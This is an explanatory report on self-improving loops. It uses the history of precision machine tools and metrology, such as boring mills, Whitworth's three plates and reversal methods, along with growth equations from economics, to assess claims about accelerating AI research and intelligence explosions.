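# How fast self-improving loops accelerate: the evidence from precision toolmaking

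## Machine tools, accuracy and the claim about self-improving loops

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or a milling machine, that shapes metal by guiding a cutter along a controlled path. Machine tools cut the shafts, cylinders, gears and screws for other machines, including new machine tools. Since the 1770s, engineers have used each generation of machine tools to help build a more accurate one, and the errors in the best work have shrunk from about a millimetre to about a millionth of a millimetre. Toolmaking is therefore a self-improving loop, a process in which a technology's output helps make a better version of that technology.

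Many researchers expect that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems do most of the work of designing better AI systems, progress will speed up sharply, perhaps with little further help from people. Toolmaking is an older self-improving loop of the same general kind, and it has run for two and a half centuries.

### Lathes, screws, plates and gauges

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutter to make round shapes. In the eighteenth century the worker usually held the cutter by hand. *English and American Tool Builders* (Roe, 1916) describes the common "pole" lathe, in which a treadle and a springy pole turned the work back and forth, and the worker applied the tool each time the work turned forward. The roundness of the part depended largely on the worker's grip. The slide-rest replaced that grip with a carriage that clamps the cutter and travels along a straight guide. Several people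 had made slide-rests before Henry Maudslay, a London machine builder, but around 1800 he combined one with a power-driven lead screw and a set of interchangeable gears, in a lathe solid enough to cut metal well.

A lead screw is the long screw that turns rotation into controlled straight movement. The one in Maudslay's lathe of about 1800 had 30 threads to the inch, so each full turn moved the cutter a thirtieth of an inch along the work. To cut a screw with 60 threads to the inch, the cutter must move a sixtieth of an inch for every turn of the work, so the lead screw must turn half as fast as the work. A 25-tooth gear driving a 50-tooth gear produces this ratio. The lathe came with 28 gears, with between 15 and 50 teeth each, so a single lead screw could produce many different threads.

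Gears can change the thread spacing of the copy, but they cannot remove an error in the lead screw. If the lead screw's threads are 0.1 per cent too far apart, every screw the lathe cuts will have the same 0.1 per cent error, and so will the screws from any later lathe that uses one of them as its lead screw. A loop that only copied would repeat its errors, so to improve accuracy toolmakers needed an outside reference, a source of accuracy independent of the parent machine.

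One such source is a reference plate, a slab of metal with one face as flat as its maker can get it. A fitter spreads a thin film of colour on the plate and slides a part across it. The colour marks the part's high spots, and the fitter scrapes those down and tries again. Maudslay kept such plates on the benches beside his workmen, who made them in sets of three by correcting each against the others.

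A gauge checks size instead of flatness. In its simplest form it is a piece of hardened steel that a part must fit, so a worker can tell whether the part is the right size without reading a scale. Brand's *Precision* describes how John Hall, who made rifles for the US Army at Harpers Ferry from 1819, used 63 gauges in three sets. The workers had one set and the inspectors another. Because gauges wear with use, Hall kept the third set as masters and checked the other two against it when they disagreed.

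### Accuracy, repeatability, resolution and tolerance

Suppose an operator sets a machine to cut rods 100 mm long, and it always cuts them about 0.1 mm too long. Three rods measure 100.099, 100.100 and 100.101 mm. The machine has good repeatability, because its results stay within about 0.001 mm of each other. It has poor accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, because its error is about a hundred times larger than that variation. Resolution is the smallest step a machine can make or an instrument can show, which might be 0.01 mm on this machine's dial. Tolerance is the range of error the designer allows in the finished part. These rods would all pass with a tolerance of 0.2 mm either way but fail with one of 0.05 mm.

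The operator can correct the error by turning the dial back ten steps. Repeatable errors are easy to fix once someone knows about them, but the operator can't detect this one from the machine's own behaviour, so someone has to measure a rod against something more accurate than the machine. That measurement has its own uncertainty, a stated range within which the measurer believes the true length lies. If the range is 0.02 mm either way, the corrected machine may still be wrong by that much, however fine its dial is.

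The same object can need widely different tolerances for different purposes. Brand quotes the writer Simon Winchester on the lock of Hall's rifle, the mechanism that fires it. The lock would work if its parts were accurate to about a fifth of a millimetre, but Hall had to make them accurate to about a fiftieth of a millimetre so that a soldier could swap parts freely between rifles.

### Wilkinson and Watt

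The first well-documented case of two machines improving each other began with a leak in James Watt's steam engine. In 1765 Watt, a Glasgow instrument maker, thought of adding a separate condenser, a vessel in which the steam could turn back to water without cooling the main cylinder. A small model worked fairly well, but at full size the piston would not seal against the cylinder wall. According to Roe, Watt could not find the workmen or the tools to fix this for about ten years. He packed the gap with cork, oiled rags, paper and old hats. One cylinder, 18 inches across, was three-eighths of an inch (nearly 10 mm) wider at its widest than at its narrowest.

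John Smeaton, one of the leading engineers of the day, saw the same obstacle. He admired the engine but predicted that it would fail because nobody could make it well enough. Matthew Boulton, the Birmingham manufacturer who became Watt's partner, thought the answer was to invest in tools. In a letter of 1769, which the Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles printed in *Boulton and Watt (III.)*, Boulton proposed a dedicated works with tools too expensive for anyone building a single engine. He reckoned that it would make engines 20 per cent more cheaply, and that the gain in accuracy would be as great as the difference between a blacksmith's work and an instrument maker's.

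Smeaton had designed the best cylinder-boring mill then available, at the Carron ironworks in Scotland in 1769. The catalogue entry for the Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770* explains why the mill was not good enough. The cutters sat around a heavy head on the end of a long bar, and only the casting held the head up. The head's weight made it cut mostly along the bottom, and it followed any bends already in the casting. The operators turned the cylinder 90 degrees three times during the job to spread the error.

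John Wilkinson, an ironmaster at Bersham in Wales, changed the arrangement in about 1775 by running a stout bar through the hollow casting, with a bearing at each end. The cylinder lay still, chained into timber cradles, while a waterwheel turned the bar, and a rack and weighted lever pushed the cutter head slowly along it. The larger Bersham bar was about 15 feet long and 12 inches thick, according to the Science Museum Group's *Model, scale 1:12 of Bersham boring mill 1775*. Because the cutter now followed the bar instead of the casting, a crooked casting would still come out straight if there was enough metal to cut away.

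In 1776 Boulton reported that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part." If the shilling was about a twentieth of an inch thick, the error had fallen from three-eighths of an inch by a factor of seven or eight. Relative to the size of the cylinder, it had fallen further, from about one part in 50 to one part in 1,000. These figures are rough, since the earlier one comes from a frustrated inventor and the later one from Boulton, who was selling the engine. The commercial result still supports them, because the engine began to sell and Wilkinson cast and bored all of its cylinders for years.

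The boring mill improved the engine, but the engine's effect on the boring mill was less direct. Wilkinson ordered the first engine that Boulton and Watt built at Soho, their Birmingham works, and used it to blow air into his furnaces. According to Spartacus Educational's *John Wilkinson*, he had cast and bored its cylinders himself. The engine helped to make iron, some of which could become more cylinders. It did not drive the boring mill, which ran on water, and an engine that only pumped up and down was poorly suited to turning a bar. Watt's rotative engine, which could turn a shaft, arrived in the early 1780s.

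The loop closed in 1796, when a steam engine began driving a mill that bored cylinders for new steam engines. Wilkinson and his brother had quarrelled the year before and stopped making cylinders, so Boulton and Watt's firm built its own foundry, according to Historic England's *When Soho Led the World*. There a 16-horsepower engine drove the boring mill through shafts and gears. Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills* describes the mill's first trial and the changes that followed. The mill vibrated badly at the trial, on 1 December 1796. The engineers replaced some gears with a worm drive and others with belts, which helped. William Murdoch, one of the firm's engineers, then gave each boring machine a small engine of its own. In October 1799 a three-horsepower engine began boring a 64-inch cylinder, which took 27.5 days.

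One full turn of the loop, its generation time, therefore took roughly twenty years. The boring mill made the engine more accurate, and in return it gained power, a site that did not depend on a river and, above all, customers. There is no sign that steam made the bores any truer, and at first it shook them. The gain in accuracy came from Wilkinson's idea about where to put the bearings. Wilkinson was not the only person working on the problem. In 1770 the Dutch founders Jan and Pieter Verbruggen built a horse-driven cannon-boring mill at Woolwich, which the Science Museum Group's *Model of horse-power gun-boring machine* ranks beside the Bersham mill for precision. Boring was therefore already improving before Watt's engine created a demand for it.

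### From the shilling to the nanometre

The main steps since then, each with a typical figure, run as follows.

| Date | Step | Figure | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Wilkinson bores a 50-inch cylinder | about 1.3 mm | error in the shape of the bore |
| about 1800 | Maudslay's production lathe | roughly 0.1 mm | accuracy of the parts it cuts |
| 1856 | Joseph Whitworth's measuring machine | 0.000025 mm | smallest difference in length it can detect |
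| about 1900 | Carl Edvard Johansson's gauge blocks, steel blocks that stack to make up any length | about 0.001 mm | error in the length of a block |
| 1980s | Diamond turning, which cuts mirrors with a single diamond edge | about 0.00003 mm | error in the shape of the surface |
| 2020s | Chip lithography, which prints circuits with light | about 0.000001 mm | misalignment between printed layers |

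The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* puts the lathe's accuracy at several thousandths of an inch. The figures in the table fall about a millionfold from the first row to the last, but they do not all measure the same thing. Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay and became the most influential toolmaker of the century, built a machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch. That figure is a resolution, and reading it as an accuracy makes it look as if toolmakers got forty times worse between 1856 and 1900, which they did not. For ordinary workshop fitting, Whitworth spoke of a ten-thousandth of an inch (0.0025 mm), which falls between the figures for Maudslay and Johansson.

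Some of the progress does not show up in measurements of error. When Whitworth set out to standardise screws, he collected bolts from workshops all over England and found that the angle between the sides of the thread averaged about 55 degrees. He proposed that angle for every size, and by 1860 most of the country had adopted his system. This shared standard allowed a nut from one workshop to fit a bolt from another, without any lathe becoming more accurate.

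The names in the table also simplify who invented what. Cantrell and Cookson (2002), in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, warn that invention in this period moved in small steps, several people often invented the same device independently, and later writers credited just one of them. They blame Smiles in particular, calling him "essentially a caricaturist". Roe drew freely on Smiles for the English chapters, so the dates and dimensions in Roe's book are more reliable than its claims about who invented what.

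### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, contains the best-known statement of the claim that this history can test. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

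The early steps are hard to fault, since they follow from the definition. The weak point is "unquestionably". If each machine can design a better one, there will be a next machine, but it might be only slightly better, or take longer to arrive than the last one. An explosion is a claim about rates, and the argument contains none. Applied to any technology, the argument is that a technology which improves the means of its own improvement will improve faster and faster, even if nobody adds more people or money.

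Toolmaking is a natural place to look for evidence of how self-improving loops accelerate. The loop is physical and easy to trace, since one lathe cuts the screw for the next. It has run for many generations of tools, and there are numbers for some periods. Roe judged that the machinist's equipment of 1775 was practically what it had been for generations, that by 1850 it was substantially that of 1916, and that most of the change came between about 1800 and 1840, a period that resembles an explosion. On Roe's account, the rapid advance of the English toolmakers ceased around the middle of the century, and most of the progressive work of the next fifty years took place in America. Extrapolating from 1840 would have suggested extraordinary progress instead.

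The comparison could still mislead in either direction. The most serious difference is that people came up with all the ideas in toolmaking, whereas Good's machine has the ideas itself, so a slow record in toolmaking might only reflect how slowly people think and train their successors. Production was also slower, since a foundry that needs four weeks to bore one cylinder cannot try many designs in a year, while a computer can copy a program in moments. Other differences could make toolmaking look too favourable to Good. The number of toolmakers and the demand for their work both grew enormously after 1775, and a burst of progress caused by that growth would look, in a table of dates and errors, much like one caused by better tools.

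## What makes a loop accelerate

### Four different claims

Better computer chips run better software for designing chips, an example from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and better lathes cut better screws for lathes. Such loops don't necessarily make chips or lathes improve faster and faster, but this is unclear from the usual vocabulary. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in human history. Others mean a technology that has completely taken over improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues define the possibilities separately.

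A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Steam engines formed such a loop by 1796, when one began boring cylinders for others.

Whether a loop is fully automated depends on who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI, working alone, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They note that firms might still employ people even then, because of regulation or slow adoption. Toolmaking never came close to full automation, because people did all the designing.

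Self-sustaining acceleration means the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with all outside inputs fixed. Suppose a town always has 100 toolmakers. If their smallest error halves in ten years, then in eight, then in six, the loop is accelerating by itself. If every halving takes ten years, precision grows exponentially, but the growth rate stays constant and the loop does not accelerate. If the halvings get quicker only because the town trains more toolmakers, the acceleration comes from outside the loop.

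The most extreme claim is that a technology grows to infinity in finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this. It means the technology passes every finite level before some fixed date. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally. A model that predicts such a date must become inaccurate before the date arrives, but it may describe the preceding years of rapid growth quite well.

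Each step from a feedback loop to automation, then to acceleration, then to infinity needs its own argument. Good went directly from machines that design machines to an explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues quote as an example of conflating these ideas. A fully automated loop can slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, and a loop that still depends on people can accelerate if better tools make them productive enough.

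### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research turns into better technology, and several recent models of AI progress start from it. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For toolmaking, we can conveniently define A as one divided by the error, so halving the error doubles A. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

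The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because some of them duplicate each other's work, as the several inventors of the slide-rest did. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it becomes to improve the technology by a given percentage as it advances. It is positive when people find the easy improvements first.

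Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Suppose the number of researchers stays constant. If β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, if the first doubling takes 10 years, the next three take 20, 40 and 80 years. If β is 0, the growth rate stays constant and the technology grows exponentially. If β is negative, each improvement makes the next one easier, and growth accelerates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the evidence puts β well above 0 in industries as different as farming and semiconductors.

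Such an industry can still grow steadily if it keeps adding researchers. The growth rate of A stays constant when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. If g_L is the growth rate of research labour and g_A is the growth rate of the technology, this requires λ g_L = β g_A, or:

g_A / g_L = λ / β = r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses r for the returns to research effort. The simplest way it describes to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by that of the input. If accuracy doubles every 20 years while the number of toolmakers doubles every ten, r is 0.5. A chart of the errors would show smooth exponential improvement, but this would not be due to the loop alone, because the improvement would begin to slow if the trade stopped recruiting.

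More intuitively, the same ratio is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, which is all the effort that has gone into the problem so far. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses cumulative effort because technology builds on past work, so doubling the workforce overnight does not immediately double the technology. When effort has been growing exponentially for a long time, the cumulative total grows at the same rate as the effort itself, and the two definitions of r agree.

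### When a technology supplies its own researchers

Now suppose that the technology does the research. For AI, Ord sets L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is how efficiently the AI systems use it. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes:

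(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, each doubling of A makes research 2^λ times faster because there are more researchers, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times harder. The growth rate therefore rises with A, and the loop accelerates, if and only if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

The table shows three cases, all with λ = 1.

| β | Returns ratio r = λ/β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Time for each doubling of A |
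|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | twice as long as the last |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same as the last |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | about 0.7 times as long as the last |

If β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes ten years, all the later doublings together take only about 24 more years, however many there are. So in this equation, any closed loop that accelerates reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, but from here on this report uses it for the returns ratio, λ/β. The exponent is greater than 1 exactly when the ratio is, so the threshold is the same, but the two values differ everywhere else. In the table, a returns ratio of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.5.

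*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two copies. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the number of researchers doubles.

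Toolmaking was never closed in this way, because a better lathe does not become a second toolmaker, though it may still increase research effort indirectly. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A raises effective research effort by φ (phi) per cent. Repeating the substitution changes the condition for acceleration from r > 1 to r × φ > 1. If r is 2 and φ is 0.25, the product is 0.5 and the loop slows down, although a fully closed loop with the same r would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues write their condition for AI as a similar product, which on their rough calibration is still below 1 but rising.

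Better tools could raise φ by letting the same toolmakers try more designs, or by bringing in money to hire more toolmakers, as sales of Watt's engine eventually paid for the Soho foundry. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both routes in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, improvements pass between fields of research and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A trade with a weak loop of its own could therefore still be part of a stronger one. Machine tools, for instance, helped to build railways, which in turn bought machine tools.

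Where the loop's boundary is drawn also matters when workshops learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds that a group of laboratories can amplify its own progress even when no member could do so alone, because each picks up improvements from the others. Whitworth learned his trade partly in Maudslay's shop, so a study of either firm alone would miss some of the feedback.

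Every version of the equation that simply adds up research labour is open to an objection from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Adding up labour implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers, which is implausible. By the same logic, enough apprentices could replace Whitworth. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks. For toolmaking, this distinction suggests a fairly low φ, because a better lathe cut metal more accurately but did none of the designing, so design would have limited progress however good the lathes became.

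### How long each turn takes

The equations so far assume that every small improvement feeds back at once. But a better lathe doesn't feed back until someone has used it to build another machine and shown that the new machine works. Ord therefore treats progress as a series of steps, with the technology staying at one level for a full turn of the loop, or one generation time, and then jumping.

If every turn takes the same time, the technology can't reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of turns fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each turn adds the square of the current level, starting from 2. The level goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, which is much faster than exponential growth. Under the same rule, the level would reach infinity in finite time if it grew continuously instead of in separate turns.

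Ord's theorem states that a staircase reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the lengths of all its turns add up to a finite total and the technology eventually passes every level. Turns that keep getting shorter may not meet the first condition. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite total, whereas turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years.

The table shows how many years a toolmaking loop takes to complete a given number of turns if it starts with an error of 1 mm and halves the error on every turn. In one column every turn takes six years, and in another each turn takes half as long as the one before, with no minimum. In the last column, the turns also halve in length, but only until they reach a minimum of six months.

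| Turns completed | Error | Every turn lasts 6 years | Turns last 6, 3, 1.5 years and so on | The same, but never under 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.25 mm | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.06 mm | 24 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 mm | 60 | 11.99 | 14.25 |
| 20 | 0.000001 mm | 120 | just under 12 | 19.25 |

If every turn of the loop takes six years, growth is exponential and continues indefinitely at the same rate. But if the first turn takes six years and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns finish within 12 years, even though each one still improves the tools by the same factor. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this pattern for AI in 1985, in which computer speed doubles in two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, with all the doublings finished after four years.

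If each turn takes half as long as the one before, the tenth lasts about four days and the twentieth about six minutes, which is too short to build and test a new machine tool. Any minimum turn length, however short, prevents infinitely many turns in a finite time. The speed-up can still be large. The loop with a six-month minimum gets from a millimetre to a millionth of a millimetre in about 19 years instead of 120. Ord thinks that AI development also has a minimum turn length, and that growth would probably be faster than exponential while the turns were getting shorter, then exponential at a much higher rate, before finally levelling off.

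Delay also limits loops that never approach infinity. Burtsev calculates how fast a small improvement can multiply as it passes around a loop. If each turn at most doubles the benefit and takes 20 years, as the exchange between boring mills and steam engines roughly did, the benefit can double at most once every 20 years. Hiring more people moves the loop closer to that limit, but raising the limit requires a shorter turn.

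Some of these results depend on how we measure the technology. On a scale that counts halvings of the error, the loop with six-year turns gains one point every six years, so its progress looks linear instead of exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose improvement looks roughly linear in the usual ratings and exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. When each turn takes half as long as the last, the 12-year limit is the same on either scale. In toolmaking, an infinite A would mean an error of zero.

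### What to look for in the record

To test whether a loop is accelerating, we need to know the gain from each turn of the loop, how long each turn takes, and how fast outside inputs grew. We also need some evidence of whether better tools increased the research effort.

The gain per turn has to compare the same quantity in successive machines, which rules out setting Whitworth's resolution beside Johansson's accuracy.

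Dates and errors alone are not enough to find the time per turn. A loop that halves its error every six years has the same average pace as one that quarters it every 12, so their records can look alike. Telling them apart requires knowing when one machine helped to make the next. The difference matters because a falling doubling time might come from bigger gains on turns of constant length. Such a loop could never reach infinity, however steep its curve.

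Outside inputs are harder to count. Erdil and colleagues describe the choice between a narrow count, such as the people working on the best chess programs, and a broad one, such as everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count can grow much faster, which makes r look smaller. They also quote a team of economists who gave up on studying the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and nobody knew how to add up the research behind them. Machine tools also drew on steelmaking, electricity and optics, so any single figure for r in toolmaking is suspect.

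It is even harder to show that better tools increased the research effort. The number of toolmakers may have grown because their tools improved, or because the population and its demand for machines were growing anyway. The speed of progress is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Burtsev shows that a heavily funded field can advance quickly without amplifying its own progress, and that a field that has just begun to amplify its progress may not look unusual for some time.

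Even good figures for a limited period would not show how far an acceleration could go. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the human population as an example of a loop that accelerated, in which more people produced more ideas for growing food, and more food supported more people. From about 200 million in the year 0, the population took 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, which brought it to about 6.4 billion in 2000. To keep up the pattern, it would have to double again before 2040, but by 2026 it had grown by only about a third.

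## How a machine can make a part more accurate than itself

A machine tool copies its own errors into its work and adds new ones, so each generation of tools ought to be worse than the last. Halsey's textbook *Methods of Machine Shop Work* (1914) traces how this would happen. To cut a gear, a milling machine uses a dividing head, which turns the blank by one tooth at a time. The head contains a worm (a short screw), a wheel that the worm drives and a plate with a ring of evenly spaced holes. All three have small errors, which add up somewhere around the gear, so the gear is less accurate than any of them. If the gears then go into a lathe, their errors combine with those of the lead screw. If that lathe cuts the worm for another dividing head, which cuts more gears, the errors grow with each cycle. Cutting also bends the metal and heats it unevenly, so even a perfect machine would make imperfect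 parts.

Halsey calls this a "vicious circle". If each trip around the circle added 10 per cent to the error, the error would double in about seven trips. Errors in the best work have instead fallen about a millionfold since 1776, so toolmakers must have found ways to break the circle.

### Copying and surpassing

A lathe can turn its own spindle and pulleys and cut its own screws, and machinists often say that it is the only machine tool that can reproduce itself. But it needs a foundry to cast the bed and a machinist to do the work, and the saying doesn't address accuracy. A lathe's carriage slides along the ways, which are long ridges on the bed, and any twist in them carries over to the part being cut. Halsey describes how fitters at the Hendey Machine Company, an American lathe maker, held a straight edge over the bed, first lengthwise and then diagonally, to check for twist, and scraped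 the ways wherever the contact was wrong. This part of the new lathe's accuracy came from the straight edge rather than from the older machine that had cut the bed.

Copying an accurate object is easier than making one more accurate than any before it. According to the ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica, somebody had to divide an original graduated scale, such as the marks on a ruler, by hand and eye, but copying its divisions onto other scales was comparatively easy. Holtzapffel's *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, a nineteenth-century manual, likewise advises toolmakers to look after a good flat plate carefully, because copying it is much less trouble than making a new original.

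Copying can spread a trade's existing accuracy but cannot increase it. Toolmakers have found several methods whose accuracy does not depend on the accuracy of similar earlier work, and Halsey mostly reserves the term "precision workmanship" for such methods.

### Three plates

The most basic of these methods produces flat surfaces. Whitworth explained it in a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Glasgow in 1840, which Halsey treats as the birth of precision work. Maudslay's workmen had already made plates in sets of three, and the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* describes Whitworth as following Maudslay, though Halsey credits Whitworth with inventing the method.

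Two plates can fit each other perfectly without being flat, because a slightly domed plate fits a slightly hollow one. In a passage that Grace's Guide reprints, Whitworth solves this by fitting a third plate to both of the others. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane. Two plates fit when every bump on one meets an equally deep hollow on the other, so a = −b. If the other two pairs also fit, b = −c and c = −a. Together, these give a = −b = c = −a. Only zero equals its own negative, so a, b and c are all zero and the three plates are flat.

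A fitter flattens the plates by repeated correction. Suppose plate A is hollow by 0.02 mm and plate B, which fits it, is domed by 0.02 mm. The fitter puts B aside and scrapes plate C until it fits A, without scraping A, so C is now domed by 0.02 mm as well. When B and C are put together, they touch in the middle and leave a gap of 0.04 mm at the edges, twice the error in each plate. The fitter scrapes about the same amount off the middle of each until they fit. One will usually end up slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but the error is now much smaller. The fitter then corrects A to match and repeats the process. According to Halsey, a good fitter needs only a few rounds to remove all detectable error.

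The algebra above treats each plate as a single line of points, but a real plate has two dimensions, and turning it face down swaps its left and right sides. CircuitousRoot, a website on the history of workshop methods, calls the usual explanation an oversimplification and recommends Wayne Moore's *Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970) to correct it. The error that goes undetected is a twist, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. If x and y are distances from the centre of the plate, the height of a twisted surface is kxy, where k sets the size of the twist.

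Suppose all three plates have the same twist, so that each has height kxy. When one is turned over onto another, like a page in a book, x becomes −x and its height becomes −kxy. This cancels the height of the plate underneath, so every pair fits although none of the plates is flat. Rotating one plate by half a turn doesn't reveal the twist, because x and y both change sign and xy stays the same. Sliding it sideways by a distance d doesn't reveal the twist either. The height becomes k(x + d)y, or kxy + kdy, and the extra term is only a slight tilt, which a loose plate can adjust to.

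A quarter turn does expose the twist, because it changes xy to −xy, so high corners meet high corners. Ash demonstrates this in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* with three sheets of paper, marking the corners H for high and L for low. If the corners of two plates are each 0.01 mm too high or too low, the plates will touch at two corners after the quarter turn and leave gaps of 0.04 mm at the other two.

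*Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions* (Ai and Wyant, 1993) shows that shapes other than a true plane can pass this test as well, though Ash suspected they could not. A twist rises and falls twice around the edge of the plate. A ripple that rises and falls four times looks the same after a quarter turn, so exposing it takes an eighth of a turn, or 45 degrees. A ripple with eight waves takes 22.5 degrees, and so on. Fitters can also reveal these finer ripples, though not the simple twist, by sliding one plate over another. Ai and Wyant compared polished glass flats by the interference of light, without rubbing them together. They used six measurements, including turns of 90 and 45 degrees, and found that their flattest surface departed from a plane by about 0.03 of a wavelength. Their accuracy depended mainly on how well they could repeat a measurement, because conditions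 in the room changed and handling disturbed the glass.

### Long nuts and closed circles

Lapping means grinding two surfaces against each other with a fine abrasive between them. To improve a screw, a toolmaker runs it back and forth through a long nut coated with abrasive. The nut touches many threads at once, so a thread that lies slightly ahead of its neighbours presses harder on the nut and wears down faster. The toolmaker also turns the nut end for end occasionally so it doesn't wear its own errors into the screw. The physicist Henry Rowland used this method in the 1880s on the screws of machines that ruled very fine lines on mirrors.

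Averaging over many threads makes the nut's position steadier than any one thread would. If 100 threads have independent random errors of about 0.005 mm each, their average has an error of about 0.0005 mm, because the error falls with the square root of the number of threads. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the threads share. If every thread is 0.1 per cent too far from the next, the nut will wear to the same spacing, and the screw will come out smooth and regular but still 0.1 per cent too long.

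A circle avoids this problem because its parts must add up to 360 degrees. Halsey gives an example with four parts. A toolmaker has a square, a tool for checking right angles, whose angle is actually 90.01 degrees. The toolmaker files three corners of a metal plate to fit it, so they are also 90.01 degrees. The plate's four corners must add up to 360 degrees, which leaves 89.97 for the last one. The square differs from that corner by 0.04 degrees, four times its own error, and the toolmaker can see which way to correct it.

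The effect is stronger when a circle is divided into many parts. Halsey describes a method that a Professor Rogers used to divide a wheel for Cornell University. An electromagnet on an arm gripped the iron wheel and turned it as the arm swung from one stop to another. A fixed magnet then held the wheel while the arm swung back. Rogers adjusted one of the stops until the required number of steps made exactly one revolution. If there are 360 steps and each is too long by one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), the wheel will overshoot by 360 arcseconds, or a tenth of a degree. Someone who can see a mismatch of one arcsecond at the end can therefore set the average step to within 1/360 of an arcsecond. This makes the individual divisions accurate only if the steps are all alike, which adjusting the stop doesn't ensure.

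Makers could also use the circle to correct toothed wheels. They built the rim from two thin rings pinned together, cut the teeth across both, then separated the rings and turned one halfway round. Misplaced teeth no longer lined up with the teeth on the other ring, and a second cut trimmed off the mismatch. They repeated this at other angles until the two rings matched in every position. A. M. Freeland, an American toolmaker, had a gear-cutting machine with a wheel of this type by 1857.

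The remaining limit is the smallest mismatch the maker can see. In *An Account of a Method of Dividing Astronomical and Other Instruments* (1809), the London instrument maker Edward Troughton described a method whose only possible errors were those of eyesight aided by the best microscopes.

### Reversal and error maps

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a machine's vertical movement is at right angles to its table. The inspector stands a square on the table and moves a gauge up its edge, and the reading drifts by 0.008 mm. The fault could lie with the machine, the square or both. Cutting Tool Engineering, a trade magazine, explains how to separate them by reversal, which means measuring twice with the sign of one error changed. The inspector turns the square to face the other way and measures again, and this time the drift is 0.002 mm. If M is the machine's error and S is the square's,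 then:

M + S = 0.008 mm

M − S = 0.002 mm

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives M = 0.005 mm, and subtracting them gives S = 0.003 mm. The inspector now knows both errors without owning an accurate square. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys many such techniques for measuring accurately without an object that someone else has calibrated.

An operator can cancel a constant error by resetting a dial, but an error that varies along a screw needs a correction that varies with it. If a screw with threads 1 mm apart has carried its nut 0.002 mm too far by a certain point, turning the nut back by 0.002 of a turn, less than one degree, puts it in the right place. A metal strip can serve as a cam that makes this correction automatically. The maker measures the error all along the screw and files the edge of the strip to a matching curve, and a lever resting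 on the strip turns the nut slightly as it travels. A computer can make the same correction using a table of errors.

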